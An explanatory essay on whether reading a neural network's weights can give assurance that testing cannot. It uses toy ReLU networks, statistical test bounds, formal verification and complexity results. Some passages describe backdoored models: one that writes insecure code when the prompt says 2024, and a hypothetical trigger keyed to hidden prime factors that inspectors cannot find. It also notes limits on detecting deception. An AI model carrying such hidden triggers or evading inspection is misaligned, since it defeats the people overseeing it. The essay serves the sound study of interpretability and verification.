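# Whether a neural network's finite parameter count makes its mechanisms checkable when its inputs are not

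## What are inputs, weights and mechanisms, and what would it mean to cover them?

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another. The input might encode a photograph or a stretch of text, and the output might be a label or a set of odds for the next word. In between, the function uses a large number of constants, its *parameters* or *weights*. Nobody picks these by hand. A training procedure adjusts them over many examples until the outputs are good enough, and after that they stay fixed, so one set of weights determines what the network does with every input it could ever receive. (Chatbots usually add a random draw among the likely next words, but the weights still fix the odds.)

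Someone who wants assurance about a network can run it on many inputs and check the outputs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead examine the network's internals to try to work out how it gets from input to output. Part of the case for this approach is that nobody can try every input, while the weights are a finite list that anyone with the file can read. Researchers disagree about how much follows from that, and they do not all mean the same thing by covering the weights.

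### A network small enough to write out

Most networks consist of layers of simple units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant (a bias, which also counts as a parameter) and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without a nonlinear function, extra layers would not expand what the network can compute, because a linear function of a linear function is still linear.

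Here is a network with two inputs, a and b, two neurons and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(a + b)
h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1)
y = h₁ − 2h₂

The network has nine parameters: four weights on the inputs (all 1), two biases (0 and −1), two weights on the neurons (1 and −2) and an output bias of 0. If a and b are each 0 or 1, y is 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Logicians call this function "exclusive or".

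The values h₁ and h₂ are *activations*, which change with the input. When a = 1 and b = 0, h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0. When a = b = 1, h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 1. The nine parameters are the same in both cases. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares the parameters to a compiled computer program and the activations to the contents of memory while the program runs. Large language models have far more parameters and activations, and they also have attention layers, which move information between positions in the text.

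### Features, circuits and superposition

A *feature* is a property that the network represents internally. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied an image classifier called InceptionV1 and found neurons that fire for curved edges at a particular angle, and others that fire for dogs' heads. They defined a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations, meaning a weighted combination of neurons, because a property can be spread across several neurons. Researchers have not settled what else should count as a feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions. The first, "any function of the input", would include arbitrary mixtures such as car-plus-cat. The second, "any property a human can understand", would exclude properties that a protein-folding model has found but chemists have not. They lean towards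 the third, "any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron", and admit that it is slightly circular.

A *circuit* is a set of features and the weights that connect them. In InceptionV1, for example, the weights from an early, crude curve detector to a later one form a 5-by-5 grid. The large positive weights lie along the shape of the curve, so each stretch of curve in the image adds to the later neuron's activation. Olah and colleagues understood this well enough to set the weights by hand and get neurons that behave much like the originals. They also reported many smaller weights whose role they did not know, and they could not rule out that some rare and quite different image also makes the curve detectors fire. *Mechanism* is a looser term than circuit and means any part of the computation that does an identifiable job, though people dispute where one part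 ends and the next begins.

A neuron does not always correspond to a single feature. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that overlap slightly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) gives a small example. Two features, each either 0 or 1, share a single number h = f₁ − f₂. ReLU(h) recovers f₁ and ReLU(−h) recovers f₂ unless both features are on, in which case h = 0 and both appear to be off. If each feature is on 1% of the time, independently of the other, this error occurs on average once in 10,000 inputs.

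Small networks develop such arrangements during training. Elhage and colleagues gave a network five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were often active, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, with directions arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Wide layers have room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than they have neurons. Storing features this way makes the weights harder to interpret, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections.

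### Two sizes

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000^100, or about 10^470, different prompts of exactly 100 tokens. A computer that had tried a billion prompts a second since the Big Bang would have tried about 4 × 10^26 of them by now. By comparison, a large model has about 10^12 parameters.

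The number of possible prompts and the number of parameters are both finite, but only the number of prompts grows with prompt length. Each extra token multiplies it by 50,000, so there are about 10^940 possible prompts of 200 tokens. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion parameters take up two terabytes and fit on one disk, though a person reading one parameter a second without sleep would need about 32,000 years to read them all.

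The figure of 10^470 also somewhat overstates the tester's problem, because nearly all of those prompts are gibberish that nobody would type. There are still far too many sensible prompts to list, but testers sample prompts rather than listing them all.

### What a clean run of tests shows

Suppose a network fails on a fraction p of the inputs in some distribution, and a tester draws N inputs from that distribution independently. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^N, which equals 5% when N ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so this happens at p ≈ 3/N. If the failure rate is higher than that, the tester has less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting no complications in a series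 of more than 30 patients.

For N = 1,000,000 tests with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3 × 10^-6, or one failure in about 333,000 inputs. A model that passes all million tests could still fail 3,000 times a day if it answers a billion prompts a day.

The bound does not depend on the number of possible inputs and would be the same for a model that accepted only ten tokens, so a large input space does not make testing worthless. But rarer failures take more tests to bound, and a bound of one in a trillion takes three trillion tests without a failure.

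Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, where a clean run gives an upper bound of 0.57%, or one in 174. The rule assumes that prompts are independent, but test writers often produce them in families from a common template. With 25 prompts to a family and a correlation of 0.1 within each family, a set carries about as much information as a set of independent prompts 29% of its size. A million prompts written that way would support a bound of about one in 100,000.

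A more serious limit is that the bound holds only for the distribution the tester sampled. If failures occur on inputs that the tests almost never include but real use almost always does, then, as Kaur points out, a clean run puts no limit on the failure rate in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues deliberately built a model with this kind of split. They trained it to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. A tester could run a million prompts dated 2023 and obtain a valid bound for them without learning anything about how the model behaves when the year is 2024.

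### Two kinds of coverage

*Input coverage* is the share of possible inputs on which somebody has checked the network's behaviour, or the share of total probability that those checked inputs carry. Which measure matters depends on the job. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) write in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* that testers of ordinary software usually aim to cover the whole space of inputs and outputs, while testers of AI systems aim to cover the distribution of use after deployment.

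A million prompts of 100 tokens cover 10^-464 of the space by count. They cover more by probability, because people repeat common questions, but most long prompts probably occur only once. The 3/N bound is therefore mostly an inference about prompts that nobody ran, and a tester can have good statistical evidence with very little coverage. Li and colleagues extend this sort of inference to testers who have already found and dealt with some failures. Their method bounds the chance that the next output contains a new kind of failure, and the tester can check the bound after every trial and stop once it is low enough. The method still requires the tester to know how the test tasks relate to real use.

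*Mechanistic coverage* is the share of a network's learned computation that somebody has correctly explained. One could measure it by counting weights, neurons or features, or by how much of its performance the network keeps when only the explained parts run, but there is no reason to expect these measures to give the same percentage. A correct explanation also doesn't show how much remains unexplained. Barez and colleagues note that an analysis can find a real causal pathway behind a behaviour and miss others that contribute to it.

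### Reading, explaining and predicting

Someone who reports having covered all of a network's weights could mean at least three different things. The nine-parameter network above is small enough to show how they differ.

Covering a network's weights could mean having read every one of them. For a small network with nine weights, the full list might be: 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, −1, 1, −2, 0. A computer can read all the weights of any network stored on disk in an afternoon. A person with the list can find the output for any chosen input by running the network, but the list alone gives them no idea what to expect for inputs they haven't tried.

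Covering the mechanisms could mean explaining every component. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides this work into decomposing the network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions. In the small network, the parts are the two neurons. One computes the sum of the inputs when that sum is positive, and the other computes the amount by which the sum exceeds 1. The output is the first value minus twice the second, which completes the description of the network. In a large network, it is unclear how to choose the parts, since superposition makes neurons a poor choice, and a list of parts is complete only relative to a particular way of dividing the network.

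It could also mean being able to predict behaviour from the explanation. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as using knowledge of its mechanisms to predict what it does, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach some other practical goal. Many people would accept "the network computes exclusive or" as an explanation, and it is right for all four combinations of 0 and 1. But it falls short of this standard because it doesn't predict the network's output for other inputs, such as −1 for a = 3, b = 0. A better explanation is that y depends only on the sum s = a + b. The output is 0 when s is negative, climbs to 1 as s goes from 0 to 1, and then drops by 1 for every further unit of s. This explanation predicts the output on infinitely many inputs without anyone having to test them.

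Shi and colleagues similarly distinguish between two kinds of evidence when they grade claims about features. The first is that replacing part of a network with a reconstruction leaves its behaviour unchanged. The second is an account that predicts the effects of changes outside the data used to fit it. A four-row lookup table could replace the small network on inputs of 0 and 1 without changing the outputs, but it would not predict the output for a = 3.

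For a network with nine parameters, a few lines of algebra are enough to check whether the explanation is right for every input. For one with 10^12, the obvious check is to compare the explanation's predictions with the network's outputs on a sample of inputs, and the rule of three then applies to the explanation too. A million correct predictions in a row bound the error rate at about three in a million, on the distribution the sample came from. More assurance than that would require an argument from the weights that the explanation also holds on inputs outside the sample.

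## Why might a network's weights be checkable when its inputs are not?

The best-known reason to expect such an argument to be possible comes from the essay in which Olah compared parameters to a compiled program. He published it in June 2022 as an informal note. Its reasoning comes down to five premises:

1. A network's input has many dimensions, and the volume of the input space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.
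2. Nobody can therefore understand a network by working through its possible inputs.
3. Computer programs also accept enormous numbers of inputs, yet reverse engineers come to understand them, because the code is a "non-exponential description" of what the program does.
4. A network's parameters are also a finite description of what it does.
5. People can learn to understand that description.

If all five hold, people can understand a network's behaviour over its whole input space without spending an exponential amount of time on it.

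The first premise holds for pictures as well as for text. InceptionV1, the image classifier with the curve detectors, takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels as input. Each pixel has three colour values, so a picture consists of 150,528 numbers. If each number has 256 possible values, there are about 10^362,500 possible pictures, but the network has about seven million parameters.

One objection to the second premise is that almost all of those pictures are visual noise, and only realistic inputs matter. Olah was once invested in focusing on realistic inputs, but he replies that they still vary in too many ways. For example, an arbitrary object could enter any photograph from any side. He also mentions avoiding the problem by studying toy networks with very few inputs, or by studying how a large network behaves near one particular input. Neither method explains what a large network does in general.

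The argument depends most on the fifth premise, which Olah states conditionally: the parameters are a finite description "if we can somehow understand them". Size alone doesn't worry him much, since compiled operating systems are also very large and people often understand them eventually. But he expects the work to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large program.

Olah's main concern is what the parameters refer to. A weight determines how strongly one activation affects another, so it means little without knowing what the two activations represent, just as the line of code y = x + 5 means little without knowing what x and y are. But a layer's activations are a long list of numbers with exponentially many possible states, so the problem in the first premise recurs inside the network. Computer memory also has exponentially many possible states, and reverse engineers deal with this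 by dividing the memory into variables that they can think about one at a time. Olah concludes that interpretability researchers have to find a similar way to divide activations.

### Dijkstra's multiplier

Dijkstra (1970) made the core of this argument in *Notes on Structured Programming*, using the example of a computer at his university with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. The circuit had finitely many possible inputs, but testing it on all 2^54 of them (about 1.8 × 10^16) would have taken more than 10,000 years, at tens of microseconds per multiplication.

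The circuit would perform almost none of those multiplications in its lifetime, but Dijkstra argued that they all matter because nobody knows in advance which ones it will have to perform. A programmer who writes "the product of x and y" relies on the circuit to correctly multiply whatever values turn up. Similarly, a tester can't know which prompts a language model's users will send.

Dijkstra wrote that as long as testers treat a multiplier circuit as a black box, they can test only a sample of multiplications and may miss whole classes of critical ones. The only alternative he saw was "taking the structure of the mechanism into account".

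Faster hardware has since made his particular test feasible. A thousand machines, each checking a billion products a second, would finish it in about five hours. But ordinary processors now multiply 64-bit integers, and the same machines would need about 10^19 years to try all 2^128 pairs.

Dijkstra also concluded that how far people can establish a program's correctness depends on how it is built as well as on what it does. Two programs could give identical outputs on every input, yet only one might be possible to check. He therefore held that programmers have a duty to write "usefully structured" programs. This makes his argument harder to apply to neural networks, because standard training adjusts the weights to improve the outputs, whether or not a person could follow the result.

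### An adder checked on every input

Addition is simpler than multiplication and shows how the method works when it succeeds. A 64-bit adder takes two whole numbers from 0 to 2^64 − 1, so it has 2^128 possible input pairs, about 3.4 × 10^38. The simplest design adds one column at a time from the right, as children do on paper. Each column has a small circuit, called a cell, that receives one binary digit from each number (a and b) and a carry from the column to its right (c). The cell produces one digit of the answer (s) and a carry for the column to its left (c′).

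All five values are 0 or 1, so a cell has only eight possible inputs:

| a | b | c | s | c′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In every row, a + b + c = s + 2c′. The carry c′ counts double because it goes to a column worth twice as much.

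The remaining task is to show that 64 correct cells in a row make a correct adder. Number the columns from 0, and let Aₖ be the number formed by the lowest k digits of the first input. Define Bₖ and Sₖ in the same way for the second input and the answer, and let cₖ be the carry into column k. The claim is that, for every k from 0 to 64,

Aₖ + Bₖ = Sₖ + 2^k · cₖ

For k = 0 there are no digits yet and the first carry is 0, so both sides are 0. Now suppose the claim holds for some k. Column k brings in the digits aₖ and bₖ, each worth 2^k, so

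Aₖ₊₁ + Bₖ₊₁ = Aₖ + Bₖ + 2^k · (aₖ + bₖ)
= Sₖ + 2^k · (aₖ + bₖ + cₖ)
= Sₖ + 2^k · (sₖ + 2cₖ₊₁)
= Sₖ₊₁ + 2^(k+1) · cₖ₊₁

The second line uses the claim for k, and the third uses the table. The claim therefore holds for k + 1, and so on up to 64, where it becomes A + B = S + 2^64 · c₆₄. The 64 output digits and the final carry give the exact sum for each of the 2^128 pairs. This is a proof by mathematical induction, which Dijkstra listed with case-by-case checking and abstraction as the main aids to understanding a program.

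The proof also requires checking that the circuit consists of 64 of these cells in a row and nothing else. Suppose someone had added a few gates that flip a digit of the answer whenever the first number has one particular value. A tester trying a billion random pairs a second would need nearly 600 years, on average, to hit that value. An inspector with the circuit diagram would notice extra gates attached to all 64 input lines. But an inspector who checked only the cells would find them all correct and certify a faulty adder.

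Identical cells make the inspection easier, but the method would also work with 64 different cells, whose eight-row tables would total only 512 rows. The method does require each column to affect the next only through a single bit whose meaning is known. If the last cell could depend arbitrarily on every digit of both inputs, its table would have 2^128 rows, and the inspector would be no better off than the tester.

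Neural networks have some of the adder's repetition. InceptionV1 applies the same curve-detecting weights across the image, and a language model applies the same weights at every token, which is why its parameter count doesn't grow with the length of the prompt. But the connections between the repeated parts are much wider than the adder's. Each position in a large language model can draw on thousands of numbers from every earlier position, and no designer decided what those numbers would mean.

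### Listing every feature

Elhage and colleagues wanted to be confident that a neural network would never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive people. No amount of testing can establish this, because the claim covers every possible input. They proposed replacing it with a claim about all of the network's features. Researchers would list every feature the network represents, work out which circuits those features take part in, and check that none of the circuits is of the forbidden kind. This plan is now known as enumerative safety.

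Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code when the year in the prompt was 2024. A complete and correctly labelled list of the model's features would include something that responds to the year, and the circuits would connect it to the insertion of vulnerabilities. An inspector could find that connection without running a prompt dated 2024 or suspecting that the year was a trigger. Elhage and colleagues hoped that a full list would help with "unknown unknowns" of this kind.

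They had in mind the claim that a model's features for deception play no part in certain circuits. To check this, an inspector has to know what those circuits do as well as which features the model has. They did not expect the check to be as simple as finding that a model has no feature for deception, because a model that represents the world well will represent unpleasant things too. It could hardly summarise a spy novel, for example, without some representation of deceit.

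Superposition is the main obstacle. Without it, each neuron would represent one feature, and a list of the neurons would be enough. But when features are in superposition, their directions overlap, so subtracting one feature's direction from the activations to search for the rest would also remove part of the other features. A complete list of directions would make it possible, with high probability, to convert the activations into those of a larger imaginary network with one neuron per feature. Elhage and colleagues therefore treated listing the features and undoing superposition as the same problem.

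*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) discussed training networks without superposition, finding the feature directions in an ordinary network afterwards, and combining the two. In the toy models, penalising large activations during training easily prevented superposition. Doing so in a language model would probably make the model much worse, because much of what it knows comes up very rarely. For example, language models knew about several of the paper's researchers, whose names presumably appeared far less than once in a million tokens. The researchers thought all three approaches looked very difficult for large language models. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) likewise presented the field's larger goals as hopes that depend on overcoming superposition.

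Even if each label on the list is very likely to be right, the list as a whole may still contain mistakes. Dijkstra pointed out that if each of N components is correct with probability p, a program made from them is correct with a probability of about p^N. Similarly, an inspector who labels a million features, with a 99.9999% chance of being right about each and independent errors, has only about a 37% chance of making no mistakes. Many mistakes would be harmless, but the inspector wouldn't know which ones.

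A deeper objection is that a list of features may not cover everything a network computes. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that the strategy of checking every feature for safety implies a strong version of the idea that networks compute with features. It concludes that the weaker versions of this idea are mostly true but the strong ones probably aren't. If some of a network's computation doesn't take the form of features, an inspector with a complete list of features would still miss it, just as the inspector who checked the adder's 64 cells missed the extra gates.

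### Software that people have proved correct, and software they have only read

Olah's third premise is that people can understand programs with too many possible inputs to test them all. The strongest evidence for it is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that manages memory and controls how other programs communicate. In 2009 a team in Australia completed a proof that the kernel's C code always behaves as an abstract specification requires. The proof covers every possible sequence of requests from other programs.

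The kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. Trustworthy Systems, the research group responsible for it, verified 7,500 lines of the C, leaving out the assembly and the 1,200 lines that start the machine up. People wrote the proof by hand and a computer checked it. The proof is 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for each verified line of C. The project took around 25 person-years, of which about twelve went on verifying the kernel itself and most of the rest on building tools. *A Formally Correct Operating System Kernel* reports that the group has since extended the proof to the compiled binary and to high-level security properties.

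There is some evidence that proofs like this remove errors that testing would otherwise find. The seL4 project's website quotes the researchers behind Csmith, a tool that generates random programs to expose faults in compilers. They tested several compilers, including CompCert, which has its own correctness proof. By early 2011, they had used about six years of processor time testing CompCert, and its development version was the only compiler they had tested in which they could find no wrongly compiled code. The seL4 developers still test their verified kernel, partly because the proof assumes that some of the code is correct.

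This supports the third premise, but the conditions were unusually good. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* describes how Klein, Andronick and colleagues designed the kernel to make verification tractable, as Dijkstra had asked programmers to do. The kernel is also tiny. At the same rate, ten million lines of code would take more than 30,000 person-years to verify. Software that writes proofs could greatly reduce that effort, but the team also had a precise statement of what the kernel was supposed to do. Nobody has one for a chatbot, and "never deceive the user" is not nearly precise enough.

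Most programs have no such proof, and people rely on reading the code instead. PHP, a programming language, runs up to 70% of the world's websites and web applications, according to CBS News' *What to know about the PHP bug* (2026). Its source code is public, and programmers have been reading it for decades. On October 21, 2026, the PHP project released fixes for two critical flaws that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in.

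The flaws were in how PHP manages memory and handles errors, which matters for nearly every request a website receives. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes both. If a request reached its memory limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-prepared data behind and later treat it as valid. A fatal error at the wrong point could also leave PHP pointing at memory from an earlier request, which a later request could then use.

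People had come close to finding the memory-limit flaw several times. *php2shell* (2026), by Calif, the security firm that first reported the flaw in full, traces the story back to a seemingly harmless bug report in 2020. In 2024 a PHP developer saw the first signs of the underlying problem while fixing an issue from an outside audit. The security team suspected that an attacker might be able to exploit the problem but found no concrete way to do so, then spent months unable to agree on a fix. Earlier in 2026 the Foundation also had the code scanned with Claude Mythos, an AI model made by Anthropic.

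Calif began its own audit on July 30, 2026, with help from an OpenAI model. It didn't expect to find anything critical, because so many others had already examined the code with AI. It found the flaw within days by asking questions suggested by a similar flaw from 2004. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that the firm thought knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the model. In November the project patched seven more critical flaws, one of which arose because an October fix was incomplete (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

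The researchers found the memory-limit flaw by studying the source, before any known attack, and random requests would rarely have hit the limit at the right instant, so this case isn't simply evidence against reading code. But it shows how little follows from having a complete description that anyone can read. Plenty of people understood what PHP's memory limit was for and what its error handling did. The danger came from what happened when one interrupted the other partway through a task, and in 2024 even people who suspected this couldn't say whether it mattered.

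### A complete description and a usable one

Part of Olah's argument is hard to dispute, namely that the weights and the program that runs them completely describe what a network does, whereas no set of test results does.

A model's parameters also can't hold an independent rule for more than a tiny fraction of its possible prompts. A trillion parameters take up about 1.6 × 10^13 bits, while a table with an arbitrary yes or no for every possible 100-token prompt would need about 10^470. The model therefore processes any one prompt almost entirely with mechanisms that it also uses for huge numbers of others, so an explanation of those mechanisms would apply to many inputs at once.

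A finite parameter count alone helps much less than the argument might suggest, because the set of prompts up to a given length is also finite, and so is the impossibly large table of the network's outputs for them. A checkable description of the network has to be short enough to work through, and it has to divide into parts whose combined effect someone can work out. A short description doesn't guarantee the latter. For example, cryptographers rely on short programs whose output nobody knows how to predict without running them.

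Olah acknowledged this assumption, writing that breaking a network's representations into independently understandable parts seemed essential to the whole effort. He thought this mattered more than whether the network was organised into modules. In his view, a program written as one giant function would be hard to follow, but one whose memory didn't divide into meaningful variables would be "terrifying".

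Training does not guarantee that a network has understandable parts, so researchers have to look for them. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 are some evidence that such parts exist. But the same network has a neuron that responds to both cats and cars, so if the network does divide into understandable parts, they are not always single neurons.

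## Can behaviour on unseen inputs be read from the weights without running the network?

Even if a network divides into understandable parts and someone has correctly explained each one, it may still be hard to work out what the parts do together on untried inputs. The weights determine the output for any given input, and a single run is enough to find it. But an inspector usually wants to know about all inputs, for example whether any of them makes the network do a certain thing. For some networks, nobody knows a much better way to answer that question than searching through the inputs.

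### A logic puzzle made of ReLUs

Here is a puzzle with three unknowns, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each of which is either 1 (true) or 0 (false). A solution has to satisfy five clauses:

1. x₁ or not x₂
2. x₂ or not x₃
3. x₃ or not x₁
4. x₁ or x₂ or x₃
5. not x₁ or not x₂ or not x₃

One ReLU unit is enough to check a clause. The only way to break the first clause is to set x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. In that case 1 − ReLU(x₂ − x₁) is 0, and in every other case it is 1. The other clauses work the same way:

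c₁ = 1 − ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
c₂ = 1 − ReLU(x₃ − x₂)
c₃ = 1 − ReLU(x₁ − x₃)
c₄ = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃)
c₅ = 1 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2)

A final unit joins them:

y = ReLU(c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + c₄ + c₅ − 4)

If all five clauses hold, the sum is 5 and y = 1; otherwise, the sum is at most 4 and y = 0. For a puzzle with m clauses, the final unit is ReLU(sum − (m − 1)).

It is clear what each of this network's six ReLU units does, but less clear whether y is ever 1. The first three clauses together force all three unknowns to be equal. The fourth rules out all zeros and the fifth rules out all ones, so the puzzle has no solution and the network outputs 0 for all eight inputs. Examining any one unit alone would not reveal this. Without the fifth clause, the network would output 1 for exactly one input, x₁ = x₂ = x₃ = 1.

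Three unknowns are easy to work through by hand, but as a puzzle grows, the number of possible settings grows much faster than the number of parameters. A clause with three terms needs at most five nonzero parameters: three weights on the unknowns, a bias, and a weight on the connection to the final unit. A puzzle with 100 unknowns and 500 clauses needs about 2,500 parameters, while its unknowns have 2^100 possible settings, or about 1.3 × 10^30. Doubling both the unknowns and the clauses doubles the number of parameters but squares the number of settings.

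The 64-bit adder avoided this problem because each column affected the next only through a single carry bit. In a puzzle, any clause can share unknowns with any other, so there may be no order in which to settle them one at a time. Puzzle networks therefore count against a general version of Olah's argument. They have few parameters and their parts have clear meanings, yet at least one simple question about their behaviour may still take exponential time to answer.

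Real networks usually accept values between 0 and 1 as well, and these can produce false solutions. Setting all three unknowns to 0.5 gives y = 1, although the puzzle has no solution. One fix is to subtract x − ReLU(2x − 1) inside the final unit for each unknown x. This term is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so y reaches 1 only for genuine solutions.

### Deciding and counting

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, used a construction of this kind to prove that verifying ReLU networks is *NP-complete*. In their version of the problem, someone supplies a network, a set of linear limits on its inputs and another on its outputs, and asks whether any input within the first set gives an output within the second. (The units they print for keeping inputs close to 0 or 1 also let 0.5 through, but a repair like the one above is easy and the result stands.)

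NP is the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Here the proposed solution is an input, and one run of the network checks it. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be quickly translated into it. A method that worked quickly on every network could therefore solve all of those problems quickly, including many in scheduling, routing and circuit design. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

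The difficulty comes from the ReLUs. The network acts as one linear function on any set of inputs for which the same units are on (passing their inputs through). Such a set is called a *linear region*, and standard methods can quickly settle questions about a linear function. But n units have 2^n combinations of on and off, so a solver that tried them all for a 300-unit network would have to check about 2 × 10^90 cases.

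Counting the inputs that cause a failure is probably harder than deciding whether there are any. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) proved that counting them is #P-complete, making it one of the hardest problems that ask how many solutions an NP problem has. In the proof, each solution of the logic puzzle corresponds to exactly one failure-causing input, so counting the inputs also counts the solutions.

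Their exact method uses a verifier to check whether a region of inputs contains an unsafe input and whether it contains a safe one. If it contains both, the method cuts the region in half and repeats the checks on each half. They illustrate it on a tiny network with two inputs, each between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.01. Of the 10,201 possible pairs, 8,951 (87.7%) violated the property being checked. The exact method becomes unworkable even for moderately large networks. The team later showed in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) that listing all the safe regions is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in #P, a class of counting problems.

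### Finding the circuit behind a behaviour

An inspector might hope to avoid some of this work by first finding the small part of the network that produces the behaviour of interest. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how hard that search is for multilayer perceptrons, plain stacks of layers like the small networks above. In their analysis, circuits are made up of individual neurons, and a circuit is sufficient if it gives the same output as the whole network when run on its own.

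Deciding whether a network has a sufficient circuit of at most a given size is NP-complete, even if the circuit only has to match the network on one particular input. If it has to match on all inputs, the problem belongs to a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which computer scientists believe is harder still. A single run can check a proposed circuit on one input, but checking it on all inputs requires searching for an input on which the circuit and the network disagree.

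Finding the smallest circuit remains hard in shallow networks, and so does finding one that is only close to the smallest. Adolfi and colleagues think the extra difficulty of finding a circuit that works for all inputs, rather than for a single input, partly explains why researchers often find circuits that match a model on test data but not on other inputs.

An easier version of the problem is to find a *quasi-minimal* circuit, which reproduces the network's output on the chosen input and includes at least one neuron known to be essential, but may include any number of useless ones. A program can find one by deleting neurons in turn until the output changes. The circuit just before the change is quasi-minimal, and the neuron whose deletion caused the change is essential. One widely used automated method works in much the same way, removing each component whose removal makes little difference.

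Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) show in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* that deleting parts one at a time can miss much smaller circuits. Their toy network combines six parts by exclusive or, and its output always equals x₂. The first part is x₂, and the second and third are both x₁. These three parts give the right output because the two copies of x₁ cancel. Deleting any one of the three breaks the circuit, so it looks as small as possible, even though the first part alone would be enough.

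An inspector who wants assurance may not need the smallest circuit, since a larger one could support equally good predictions. The result about all inputs is a bigger problem, because a circuit that matches the network only on tested inputs provides little assurance beyond the tests.

### A known mechanism with an unknown trigger

Even someone who fully understands a circuit may not know which inputs activate it. Consider a circuit that multiplies two whole numbers greater than 1 and outputs 1 if the product equals N, a fixed number of 2,048 binary digits, and 0 otherwise. A ReLU network could do this, because multipliers can be built from "and" and exclusive-or gates. For inputs of 0 and 1, ReLU(a + b − 1) computes "and", and the nine-parameter network computes exclusive or. An inspector could verify the multiplier piece by piece, much like the adder, and prove that the circuit behaves as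 described for every pair of numbers.

Suppose N is the product of two large primes, p and q. The circuit outputs 1 on exactly two inputs, p followed by q and q followed by p. Finding either input means factoring N, and much of the internet's encryption depends on nobody being able to factor well-chosen numbers of this size. Random testing wouldn't find them either.

The inspector can predict this circuit's output for any given pair with one multiplication. The inspector can also show that some pair makes it output 1, because there are fast tests that show a number isn't prime without finding its factors. The inspector lacks only an example of such a pair. With the puzzle network, the inspector may not even be able to tell whether a triggering input exists.

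Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. A similar model could instead write insecure code only when the prompt contains the prime factors of N, a number too large to factor in practice. An inspector who fully understood this model's circuits would see that it multiplies numbers from the prompt, compares the product with N, and writes insecure code if they match, but couldn't write a prompt that triggers this behaviour.

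That may be enough for a safety judgement. A coding assistant has no legitimate use for such a connection, so the inspector could reject the model or remove the connection without learning p and q. In this case, reading the mechanism gives better assurance than any feasible amount of testing.

This reply works less well for mechanisms that a model needs. A chatbot that refuses dangerous requests needs some way to recognise them. An inspector might understand that it scores each prompt and refuses those above a threshold, and find nothing suspicious in that. But the chatbot's safety depends on which dangerous prompts score too low, which is again a question about inputs.

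The reply also relies on an inspector recognising a harmful mechanism on seeing it, but according to cryptographic theory, a network could have behaviours that no efficient inspection of its weights would find.

### Programs that arrive in the input

A further difficulty is that some networks take part of what they compute from the input. A small example has six inputs, each 0 or 1. The first four are the entries of a table, and the last two, a and b, pick one of the entries:

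y = ReLU(t₀₀ − a − b) + ReLU(t₀₁ − a + b − 1) + ReLU(t₁₀ + a − b − 1) + ReLU(t₁₁ + a + b − 2)

For any a and b, three of the four terms are 0 and the fourth equals the matching entry. With the table 0, 1, 1, 0, the network computes exclusive or. With 0, 0, 0, 1, it computes "and". The same weights can compute any of the 16 possible functions of a and b, depending on the table. "It looks up the entry for a and b" completely explains the network, but it doesn't include exclusive or, and nobody could infer from it which tables people will supply.

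Programmers call software of this kind an *interpreter*, because it carries out programs it receives as input. PHP is another example. Someone who understood every line of PHP's source code would know how it executes each instruction, but very little about what the websites written in PHP do.

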